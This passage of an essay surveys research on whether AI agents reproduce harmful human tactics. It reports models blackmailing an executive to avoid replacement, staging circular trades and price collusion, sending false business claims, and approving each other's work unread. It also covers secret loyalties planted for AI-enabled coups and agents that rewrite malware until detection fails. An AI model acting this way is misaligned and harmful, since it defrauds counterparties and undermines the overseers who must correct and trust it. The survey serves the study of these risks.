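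If the base model matched real teachers perfectly, a behaviour that used the full 10 nats would occur about once in 22,000 cases. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a student's remarks with silence. They conclude that the agent had probably moved further from real people than from the base model.

The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an agent can use a small KL budget to switch a base model into simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show. It doesn't show that the most rewarding strategies are generally simple, which the theorem also requires, and the behaviour it produced, a teacher staying silent, is not catastrophic. The theorem is also about an ideal learner that nobody could build. Still, the result gives a reason not to treat a modest KL penalty as a guarantee against novel harms.

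### Imitators that ask for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of the demonstrator's behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. When the explanations disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person what to do, and these requests become rare over time. With high probability, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so a KL penalty tied to the imitator is at least as strict as one tied to the demonstrator.

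In theory, this would close the loophole for novel events, but nobody knows how to build a practical version, and the method would need people available to answer its queries. Its guarantee also covers only acts that the demonstrators never attempt, not those they sometimes commit. If managers under pressure commit fraud 3% of the time, a cautious imitator that has learned this accurately will give fraud nearly the same probability, and a trained agent can still commit fraud while diverging from the imitator by a little over 3.5 nats.

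One commenter on the paper by Cohen and colleagues suggested checking a model's output at several scales, because text that looks normal word by word may look strange in summary. A summary would expose the silent teacher, but it might be less useful against a fraudster whose paperwork still describes an ordinary purchase when summarised.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a later design with a similar limitation. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a very large loss is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and believes it could lose a great deal. If its expected reward falls below a set threshold, it hands control to a trusted mentor. The mentor also takes over at random times, less and less often, so the agent can learn from what the mentor does.

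Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, almost all of the time. They also prove that it won't bring about any event that is simple to describe before a mentor has done so. This is a strong result about novelty, although it again concerns an idealised agent that no computer could run exactly. It offers less protection against fraud, because once a mentor has falsified an account, the proof no longer rules out the agent doing so too.

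### Prompting for honest people

A defender of imitation can reply that if a prompt about a missed target makes fraud more likely, a prompt about an honest manager should make it less likely. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building the reference population this way, by telling a language model that it is a good person who wants to accomplish the task and asking it to describe how. According to the essay, the answer should usually be what a good person would do.

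The reply is sound, but its strength depends on how well the prompt separates honest people from dishonest ones. The same essay points out that the model might produce someone who merely thinks he is good. In the invented dataset, 19,400 of the decisions under pressure were honest and 600 were fraudulent. Suppose that everyone who decided honestly would accept the description "a good person", and so would half of the fraudsters. The prompt would then leave 300 frauds among 19,700 decisions, and the rate would fall only from 3% to 1.5%. If just one fraudster in ten would accept the description, the rate would fall to 0.3%. Since fraudsters usually try to pass for honest people, and some believe their own excuses, a prompt that relies only on self-description may be closer to the 1.5% case.

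Optimisation can then undo the benefit of prompting for honesty. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could raise the rate of fraud from 0.3% back to 3%, its level without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, constant fraud would incur 5.8 nats of divergence with the prompt, compared with 3.5 without it. The extra 2.3 nats may be enough to prevent fraud when it is only slightly more rewarding than honesty, but not when it is much more rewarding.

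The essay also notes that prompting for a good and *extremely capable* person, rather than just a good one, raises the chance of a bad outcome, such as a well-meaning biologist whose invention makes engineered pandemics easier. Drawing many samples and keeping the best brings in increasingly improbable characters, one of which might be a deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist. The essay concludes that quantilizing a language model increases its danger about as much as its power. A commenter on the essay replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate at all, and considered an unsafe training population a bigger problem than the selection.

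Developers have stronger ways to make a model imitate honest people than adding a sentence to its prompt. They can remove accounts of fraud from the training data, hire demonstrators whose work they check, or use post-training to strengthen an honest persona. These methods could make fraud under pressure very rare. To confirm that, developers would have to measure the fraud rate in the situations where people are most tempted, because a model that starts with a 3% rate in those situations may look as honest in an ordinary month as one that starts at 0.003%.

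## Whether trained models use the harmful tactics in their data

Researchers have begun to measure what language models do in situations where harmful tactics would be useful, mostly by putting them in charge of simulated businesses. Nearly all the models in these experiments are post-trained assistants, so the results are evidence about imitation of human data only to the extent that it survives post-training.

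### Circular trades under a revenue target

In a circular trade, two firms sell each other goods at an inflated price so that both can record revenue, although neither has gained anything. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the chance to do this in a simulated coffee supply chain of two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. A separate agent ran each firm and could message or trade with any other. In the main experiment, agents had to maximise net income over 90 simulated days. Sugiura and colleagues tried eight models as one of the roasters and observed no misconduct, and none of the eight messaged the rival roaster.

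They then gave both roasters a revenue target of $20,000 for a 30-day run, more than any model had earned without a target. In the prompt, they threatened to replace an agent that missed the target, and they left the method up to the agent. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, always ran one roaster, while four models took turns running the other. Other runs had a target of $8,000 in net income, some with an accounting rule that marks overpriced stock down to its market value at the end of the run. The table gives the number of runs, out of three, in which the roasters made a circular trade at an inflated price.

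| Model running the other roaster | Revenue target | Net-income target, no markdown | Net-income target, with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one run with a revenue target, two copies of Astra sold each other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price, and each recorded $30,000 of revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but turned down Astra's offer, objecting that the revenue would have no real economic substance.

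To inflate net income, each copy of Astra sold the other a kilogram of unroasted beans for $12,000, about 1,700 times what it had cost. The seller could record a profit at once, while the buyer kept the beans on its books as a $12,000 asset. One of the firms then turned away real customers because filling their orders would have meant roasting the expensive beans. After the markdown rule made this scheme mostly pointless, the two Astras manipulated the market price that the rule relied on by no longer selling speciality coffee to retailers and instead selling it to each other at the highest price the rule allowed.

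These tactics are familiar from human behavior. Sugiura and colleagues describe the schemes as well known from human accounting fraud, and an auditor would need little or no new training to question a price of $12,000 for a kilogram of beans. Traders have also often tried to move the price that determines the value of their own holdings.

The jump from no misconduct to a circular trade in every run is an extreme example of how a tactic can be rare overall but common under pressure. But each pairing had only three runs. If Sonnet accepted such offers half the time, it would still refuse three in a row one time in eight. The simulation's rules also didn't forbid the trades, and Astra proposed them openly, so Astra may have treated the simulation as a game with a loophole.

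In the simulation, Sugiura and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, either warning that an outside auditor would report trades away from market prices or stating that revenue without economic substance is fraud. With either sentence, two copies of Astra made no inflated circular trades in three runs. Instead, they sold real coffee below cost, took in about $17,000, and missed the target.

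### Collusion without an explicit agreement

Sellers can keep prices high without communicating. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put inexpensive models from four providers in a simulated market with four firms. Each round, every firm set a price after seeing the last 20 rounds of prices and its own sales. Lee prompted the models to seek the highest possible long-run profit, without mentioning coordination or rivals' strategies. Lee scored the outcome on a scale from 0% (the profit firms earn when they compete) to 100% (the profit they would earn if they priced as a single monopolist).

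Markets of four Claude Haiku 4.5 firms reached 79%, and markets of four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite firms reached 72%. DeepSeek's model reached 24%. GPT-5 nano got no extra profit because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Keeping prices at the monopoly level required restraint, since a firm that undercut the other three could raise its profit for that round by about 70%.

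Rivalry between AI systems did not reliably reduce collusion here, although Grilo expected rival systems to hold each other in check. Mixing two models sometimes produced more collusion than either model's own market and sometimes less. Only the market with one firm from each provider was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Economists have studied this tactic, price leadership, among human firms since at least the 1950s. It is hard to punish because antitrust law generally requires an agreement.

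*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) examined what keeps collusion going. Two agents repeatedly checked each other's work on computer code. A rule allowed them to approve a partner's work only after receiving its complete log, but messages were far too short to carry a log, so agents could follow the rule only by rejecting the work. Agents earned points when their verdict matched the true quality of the work, so approving usually earned points. With points, many pairs soon approved each other's work in the same episode, but without them, none of the 15 pairs of each of three models ever did.

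The habit then outlasted its cause. After Cahyono told the agents that points had stopped, pairs of GPT-6-Luna still approved each other's work in 56% of episodes, pairs of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 100% and pairs of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 97%. Erasing both agents' memory ended it immediately. (These rates cover only pairs that had begun colluding within ten episodes, so they may overstate persistence.)

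Colleagues signing off each other's paperwork unread is a familiar problem, and this was a mild version because the agents could not have approved anything while following the rule. Breaking this one unworkable rule also did not make them generally dishonest. In exploratory tests on GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked colluding agents whether they had received the complete log, and none lied to protect its partner in 60 answers. They approved work that the partner had admitted might be wrong in 2 of 27 cases, compared with none of 27 for agents with no history. When Cahyono lifted the message limit, colluding agents of all three models read the logs and approved only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

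### False claims in business emails

The CoffeeBench prompts pushed agents hard towards a numerical target. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied agents without such a push. They analysed 2,583 emails from a simulation in which agents, typically four at a time, run competing vending-machine businesses for a year. The agents had instructions to run their businesses profitably, and the prompts neither encouraged nor discouraged deception or collusion.

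Li and colleagues had a language model label each email, and checked factual claims against the simulator's records. They classed an email as misaligned if it contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to coordinate retail prices. By this definition, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, and such emails appeared in all 20 simulations. Rates for the 13 models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, with no clear link to business performance. Repeating the analysis with labelling models from two other developers gave overall rates of 11.5% and 10.4%.

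About 21% of the misaligned emails involved collusion. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to a competitor that they both charge $2.50 for snacks and $3 for water. People in business fix prices this way too. About 65% were false claims, often that the sender had paid a bill or delivered goods. People tell creditors such lies, but these agents may not have been lying. All 137 false claims about payments concerned facts the agent could have looked up in its bank ledger. In 73% of cases, it had read the ledger within the previous simulated day and still got the facts wrong.

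The agents' intent is hard to establish. Of the 218 misaligned emails with a summary of the agent's reasoning, 33 had summaries confirming that the misconduct was deliberate, mostly in cases of collusion. None of the 131 false claims with a summary had such confirmation. But for 69 emails that looked innocent, the reasoning showed that the agent knew it was misrepresenting something. The 12.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often these agents lie, though a false claim does the same damage to a supplier waiting for payment whether or not it was deliberate.

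The results on pressure are less clear than CoffeeBench would suggest. Agents with falling revenue were not detectably more likely to send misaligned emails, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. Agents short of stock had about 1.6 times the odds of sending one, though this result weakened under the other labelling models. The other party's conduct had the clearest influence. An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from someone had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. Falling revenue is a milder form of pressure than a threat of replacement, which may explain part of the difference.

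### Auctions under supervision and under pressure

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that tested supervision and pressure together. Five sellers and five buyers traded metal over 30 rounds, with GPT-4.1 playing all ten in the main runs. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. When sellers could message each other, their written reasoning contained more attempts to coordinate, and the average trade price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 when they couldn't. The higher price was still barely above the competitive level.

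In some runs, Agrawal and colleagues warned the sellers that a monitor was reading their messages and that colluders would lose their licences. The average price fell to $86.24. In other runs, a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers with poor profit margins, and the average price rose to $96.26. When sellers received both the warning and the threat, the average price was $96.16, so supervision made almost no difference under pressure, although it had reduced collusion in ordinary conditions.

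In CoffeeBench, by contrast, a warning about an audit worked even though the agents faced replacement. The auditor was going to examine the trades, while the auction monitor read only messages. Astra is also more than a year newer than GPT-4.1. Either difference could explain the result.

Collusion didn't raise the auction sellers' total profit. Those under pressure charged more than those in the ordinary runs, but they made fewer sales. Human cartels have the same problem when they ask too high a price.

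All the tactics found in these commercial experiments have human precedents, partly because researchers looked for tactics that already had names. Li and colleagues based their categories largely on competition and consumer law, and Sugiura and colleagues counted only circular trades above a set price. Either team could have mistaken a new method of cheating for ordinary business.

### Blackmail to avoid replacement

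The best-known experiment on coercion is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. They tested 16 models from several developers, giving each access to a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down and replace it. In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

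Blackmail is an old human tactic, and threatening to reveal an affair is perhaps the standard example. The model's situation has less precedent, because no human employee has faced being deleted and replaced by a newer version.

Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. The emails placed the threat and the compromising secret side by side, and offered hardly any other way to prevent the shutdown. Lynch and colleagues conceded that they had deliberately limited the options, and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The 96% is therefore evidence only about one extreme situation, and can't be used to estimate how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone.

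Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it wrote in its reasoning that it thought the situation was real (about 55% of runs) than when it wrote that it was probably in a test (6.5%). This counts against the related objection that the models may have recognised a test and played along, although a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what caused its behaviour.

Later models from the same company behave much better in this test. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely. The results for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are weak evidence, because Anthropic trained both on scenarios that closely resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The perfect scores of models after Haiku 4.5 are more convincing,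 though Lynch and colleagues published the scenario in 2025, so newer models' training data may include descriptions of it.

### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer technical account from the same company, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered two explanations for the behaviour. Rewards during post-training might have encouraged it by accident, or safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned from text. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any tasks in which the model used tools such as email.

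On this account, Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AI characters in such stories usually do. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as blaming internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Cohen and Hutter had doubted that an imitator would mistake its situation for fiction unless someone supplied the beginning of such a story, which the blackmail scenario arguably did.

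Kutasov and colleagues found that in a related test, where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This would be expected if safety training had tied good conduct to the character called Claude without changing the model's general idea of an AI. The researchers also trained a model on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, and misconduct fell significantly even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger collection, which combined such stories with documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

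Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined a similar temptation reduced average misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. So developers who hope to make an imitator honest by showing it honest demonstrators may need the demonstrators to explain their reasons.

This evidence makes the explanation plausible but doesn't settle it. Stories about good AI systems could suppress blackmail whatever caused it. Kutasov and colleagues also argue that rewards were not to blame, citing the fact that conduct kept improving during reinforcement learning. But in the test that Anthropic describes, the reinforcement learning used tasks aimed at harmlessness. The test therefore provides little evidence about rewards for succeeding at other kinds of work, which could have taught a model to pursue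 its goals ruthlessly.

### Narrow training and villainous personas

Other experiments support the idea that models learn bad characters from text and can slip into them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without mentioning them. The training contained nothing about ethics or AI. Yet about 20% of the model's answers to a selection of unrelated questions were seriously misaligned. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice.

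As a control, Betley and colleagues trained another copy of the model on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class. That copy learned to write the same kind of code but did not become misaligned, so the apparent motive seems to have made the difference. In the main experiment, the data showed an assistant secretly harming its users, and the model may have fit that data by adopting a generally malicious character.

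*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, reports something like that character inside GPT-4o. The researchers searched the model's internal activity for patterns that changed when narrow training made it misbehave broadly. The most important was a "toxic persona" pattern, which was most active on text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

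This fits the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training mostly selects among personas the model already has. It also weakens the claim that an imitator's misconduct will be limited to one predictable kind. A person who cuts corners on security usually doesn't want to enslave anyone, but a villain in a novel might do both, and the model learned from novels as well as from people's conduct. The rule-breaking of Cahyono's agents stayed narrow, but they had picked it up during a conversation, whereas Betley and colleagues changed the model itself.

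### Varying what a model reads about AI

The most direct way to test whether a model's conduct comes from its data is to change the data and train again from scratch. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using small models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI and of evil non-human characters removed. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus many artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

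Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor could secretly make the new system loyal to the old one. Some scenarios resembled situations in the artificial documents, and others came from textbooks that the documents didn't cover. The table gives the share of bad choices before post-training.

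| Training text | Questions like those in the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The text about AI in a model's training data clearly affects its answers. But random guessing would produce the bad action half the time, so the 45% may partly reflect guessing by a small model. Adding bad examples had a small effect. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, and only that effect extended to the other questions.

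The differences partly survived post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made the bad choice in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories of bad AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that more examples of bad behaviour early in training may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

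Choosing an answer in a short quiz is very different from running a business. More importantly for the argument about human tactics, Tice and colleagues varied what models read about AI but left accounts of human fraud and blackmail in the data. The experiment is good evidence that what a model learns about AI affects its behavior, but it can't show whether a model that had never read about a false invoice would think of one.

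### Reward as a rival explanation

The data may matter less than they seem to. If deception earns money, any system rewarded for profit may learn to deceive, whether or not people have written about how to do it.

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou had two small language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, then trained them on the versions the audiences preferred. In the sales simulation, a 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. In the election simulation, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation, and on social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Deception and disinformation rose even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful.

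These results show that rewarding success can increase deception without anyone asking for it. The reward may not have created the deception, though, because the models had already been trained on a great deal of human advertising and politics, and some of their messages were deceptive before the extra training. Rewarding sales would make those messages more common. The tactics, such as exaggerating a product's qualities, are also familiar from human behavior.

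Stronger support comes from programs trained without human data. Lee recounts that in 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple reinforcement learners set prices against each other, learning only from their own payoff history. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level, punished a rival that undercut them, and later returned to the high price. Some economists dispute how much of this was real coordination, since programs that explore too few prices can produce a similar pattern. If the finding holds, programs can learn this tactic without human data, as they can learn chess.

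That conclusion probably doesn't extend to blackmail. A pricing program chooses from a short list of numbers and can try each one many times. A program that started by producing random letters would almost never write a threatening email, and so would almost never be rewarded for one. When a tactic depends on language and on knowledge of what people fear, a program may have to learn it from human text before reward can make it common.

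### Experiments that separate data from reward

An experiment can separate the two explanations only by changing the data while keeping the reward fixed, or the reverse. Tice and colleagues changed the data and the models' conduct changed, so data can affect conduct without any new reward. Cahyono tested the same models with and without points, and collusion began only with points, so an incentive can be necessary even for a model trained on text about human collusion. But the points were part of a conversation and did not retrain the models, which had already been through whatever reinforcement learning their developers used. The CoffeeBench and blackmail experiments can't separate the two explanations, because every model in them had already been trained on both human text and rewards.

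None of these experiments removed accounts of a human tactic from a model's training text and then rewarded the model for profit. Developers could do this by training two models that differ only in whether their training text describes circular trading, then rewarding both for increasing revenue in a simulated market. If only the model trained on those descriptions made circular trades, the descriptions would be the source of the tactic. If both models made them equally often, reward alone would be enough to produce the tactic, and removing accounts of fraud would do little to prevent it. Reward might then produce unprecedented schemes just as easily.

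Such an experiment would take a lot of computing and be hard to control. Each of the small models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours of processor time, and a filter would miss many indirect descriptions of the tactic. A capable model might also work out the scheme from the rules of accounting. When Astra proposed exchanging overpriced beans, it argued from how the simulation scored sales and unsold stock. It may have been recalling what dishonest managers do, but a system that understood only the scoring rules could have come up with the same plan.

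## Whether defences against human offenders work against AI systems

Whether an AI system copied a harmful tactic from people or worked it out from the scoring rules, its victims have to rely on defences that societies built against human offenders. Some of those defences work only because people have limits. A swindler has to spend time on each victim, a plotter needs helpers who may refuse or go to the police, and both fear prison. An AI system using the same tactic may not share these limits.

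Most of the evidence comes from people who used AI systems as tools. It is good evidence about the effects of automating an offence, but weaker evidence about what a system would do unprompted.

### The price of an offender's time

Most phishing emails are unconvincing because a convincing one takes hours or days to prepare, according to *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025). The offender has to research the victim and pose as her bank, her manager or a friend stranded abroad, which is only worthwhile if the victim is wealthy. Carlini, a security researcher, expected language models to do the same work for a tiny fraction of the cost, and estimated that models had become 100 times cheaper over the previous three years.

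An attempt is worth making if

chance of success × amount stolen > cost of the attempt

Suppose, with invented figures, that one target in 50 falls for a well-researched message. If the research costs $200 per target, the offender needs victims who can lose more than $10,000. If it costs $2, anyone who can lose more than $100 is worth approaching. People with modest savings were safer than the rich because targeting them was unprofitable, not because they were better defended.

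Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes AI automating more skilled work. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and links to the Chinese state used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved each escalation. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. At that ratio, one person could oversee more than 20 intrusions at once, though choosing targets and checking results would take some of that person's time.

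The group relied overwhelmingly on free tools that security testers already use, and the code it wrote itself mainly connected those tools to Claude. The campaign stood out for its speed and small staff, but network defenders probably already knew most of its techniques. Claude also hindered the operators because it often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so somebody had to check its results. Outsiders can't verify the estimate of 80 to 90%, because Anthropic derived it from internal records of its own product.

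By September 2026, this way of working had spread well beyond states. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them copied login credentials from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. An attack that long could start on a Friday evening and end before anyone returned to the office. Anthropic cautions that it selected its most notable cases and that they aren't typical of misuse.

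Detecting known patterns in an intruder's software has always given defenders time, because the intruder then has to rewrite it. In another case from the same report, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to do the rewriting. The agents checked whether security products detected the group's software and revised it until they no longer did. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders write them.

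The danger is greatest for defences that recognise one instance of a tactic, such as a particular piece of code. Defences that work against the tactic in general, such as offline backups, are harder to weaken this way, although backups do not protect against data theft.

### Old schemes and new offenders

*Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) examined many kinds of misuse and concluded that offenders were adding AI to their existing methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models.

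The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Poipet Scam Network Using ChatGPT Across Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026) describes a case from the following summer that fits that description. A Cambodian network ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time, and its members used ChatGPT to translate messages, build false identities and make pictures of forged documents. All of these scams are older than chatbots. OpenAI thought the network might have interacted with hundreds of targets. The scammers mentioned losses of thousands of dollars to each other, but OpenAI couldn't verify them.

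The scam network had only hundreds of targets, although it could generate messages almost without limit. It still employed people and spent effort on recruiting and controlling them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026), some conversations referred to detention and attempts to escape, so some of the staff may have been trafficked. If AI could already do all the work of a scam, a gang would have little reason to fly in workers and hold them.

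AI does remove one traditional warning sign of a scam, clumsy English. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that scammers used ChatGPT to write messages that might be more engaging and sound less foreign. People who relied on that sign will have to look for others, such as a request to keep the conversation secret.

Persuasion used to depend on scarce talent. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Nobody knows how much of this advantage would carry over to fraud, where the persuader has to keep up a lie and the victim may become suspicious. But the largest losses in the FBI's figures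 come from swindlers who talk people into handing over their own money, and a cheap, tireless and highly persuasive AI system would suit that work.

OpenAI has also met a tactic that it considered new. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer whose content criticised the United States. As before, whether the tactic is new depends on how broadly it is defined. Under a broad definition it is old, because theatres used to fake support for performers by paying people to applaud.

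Anthropic's account sounds more alarming than OpenAI's. Anthropic says that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools that used to separate states from individuals, and that a sophisticated attack no longer requires a sophisticated attacker. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users no longer stood out by their technical skill but by their orchestration, meaning how well they set AI systems to work together.

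The two companies may be describing different aspects of the same thing. An offender can use an old tactic that they could not have carried out without AI. Researchers call this added ability "uplift", and a system can provide a great deal of it without inventing anything. This complicates the argument that familiar harms are easier to handle. Defenders can still recognise the tactic, but they have judged its likelihood partly by how many people could carry it out, and that estimate is now out of date.

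### Accomplices who refuse or inform

A large fraud or surveillance programme needs staff, who are a risk to whoever runs it. Carlini points out that someone who has to read a dissident's messages may find the work wrong and refuse it or go to the press. Developers train language models to turn down harmful requests, so his claim that a model will never refuse is too strong, but it raises the question of how often models obey where people wouldn't.

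Nils Köbis and colleagues tested whether people and language models would follow instructions to cheat, in experiments published in *Nature* in 2025. In one task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. Some participants instructed an agent, either another person or a language model, to report for them. When told to cheat as much as possible, fewer than half of the human agents complied, while the models usually did. Warnings against cheating on that particular task made the models more honest, but mostly didn't stop the cheating altogether.

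The people giving the instructions also asked for more cheating when they could set a general goal, such as favouring profit over accuracy, than when they had to spell out the false report. Similarly, a manager can tell an AI system to hit the quarterly target without asking anybody to lie. The stakes in these games were small and the models are now old, so the rates won't apply to current systems, but the finding about how people give instructions should hold for longer.

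Köbis and colleagues measured obedience, and nobody in their experiments could report a crime to an outsider. It seems reasonable to infer, though they don't, that replacing staff with AI systems would also remove potential informers, and with them many of the tips that expose fraud. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraud needs five clerks and each has a one in ten chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. If AI systems that never report anything replace four of the clerks, that chance rises to 90%.

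However, using an AI accomplice can expose an offender in another way. People who use ChatGPT or Claude for crime leave a record of what they do on the computers of a company that looks for criminals. The Cambodian network used ChatGPT to record its workers' debts and fines. Operators of a Russian influence campaign used it to write internal reports on their activity, and OpenAI learned a good deal from those reports. This protection covers only models that a company runs for its customers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can run it without the developer seeing what they do.

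Offenders can also deal with accomplices by keeping them unaware of the operation, as that Russian campaign shows. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes organisations and journalists that weren't what they seemed. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the operators set up a research centre aimed at Latin America and hired local people, who interviewed experts and wrote reports in good faith. OpenAI believes these employees didn't know who they were working for. If so, they could hardly have refused to take part in the operation or informed on it.

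OpenAI rated the campaign at the second-highest level of a scale of impact because politicians in several countries had probably commented in response. No operation it had previously disrupted had reached that level, so the operation with the most impact was one in which human employees did much of the visible work. Some caution is needed because the operators exaggerated, asking ChatGPT to find incidents they could claim credit for but had not been involved in.

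### Replacing the people a coup needs

If offenders no longer needed accomplices, the change would matter most for coups, which often fail because the plotters can't win over enough of the army. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could weaken this check. They note that anyone who seizes power today depends on other people to fight, administer and obey. If AI systems and robots could do that work, a leader could manage with far fewer willing people.

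They describe three ways this might happen. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems built to be loyal to that leader personally. Someone with access to the training process could plant a secret loyalty in a system. That system might then pass its tests, be used in government and the armed forces, and help build its successors. Or a handful of people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks that nobody else could match.

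These all rely on tactics that coup plotters have already used: loyal guards, infiltrators and better intelligence. AI makes each more dangerous because fewer people have the chance to refuse. Coup-proofing would probably be less effective too, because dividing the armed forces offers little protection if copies of one model make the decisions in every unit.

The argument depends on how much of a state its leaders hand over to AI systems. As long as people carry the weapons and run the ministries, a plotter still has to persuade them, however good his software is. Armed forces would have to automate a great deal before a leader could do without soldiers, and officers who fear being replaced have reason to resist. Any secret loyalties in the AI systems would also have to go undetected in tests by people who know what to look for.

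Davidson and colleagues think the check can be rebuilt. They want developers to make systems that refuse to help with coups, auditors to search for hidden loyalties, and several parties to share access to the strongest capabilities. If that worked, AI systems might be harder to recruit than soldiers, because a plotter can't bribe them or threaten their families. But soldiers make up their minds separately, while a method that gets one copy of a model to cooperate will probably work on all the others.

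### Whom the law can punish

Prison and fines deter people who fear them. An AI system has no liberty or money to lose, so courts look for a person or company behind it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the passenger a few hundred dollars. A similar California law, AB 316, has been in force since January 2026. It prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from answering a civil claim by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously.

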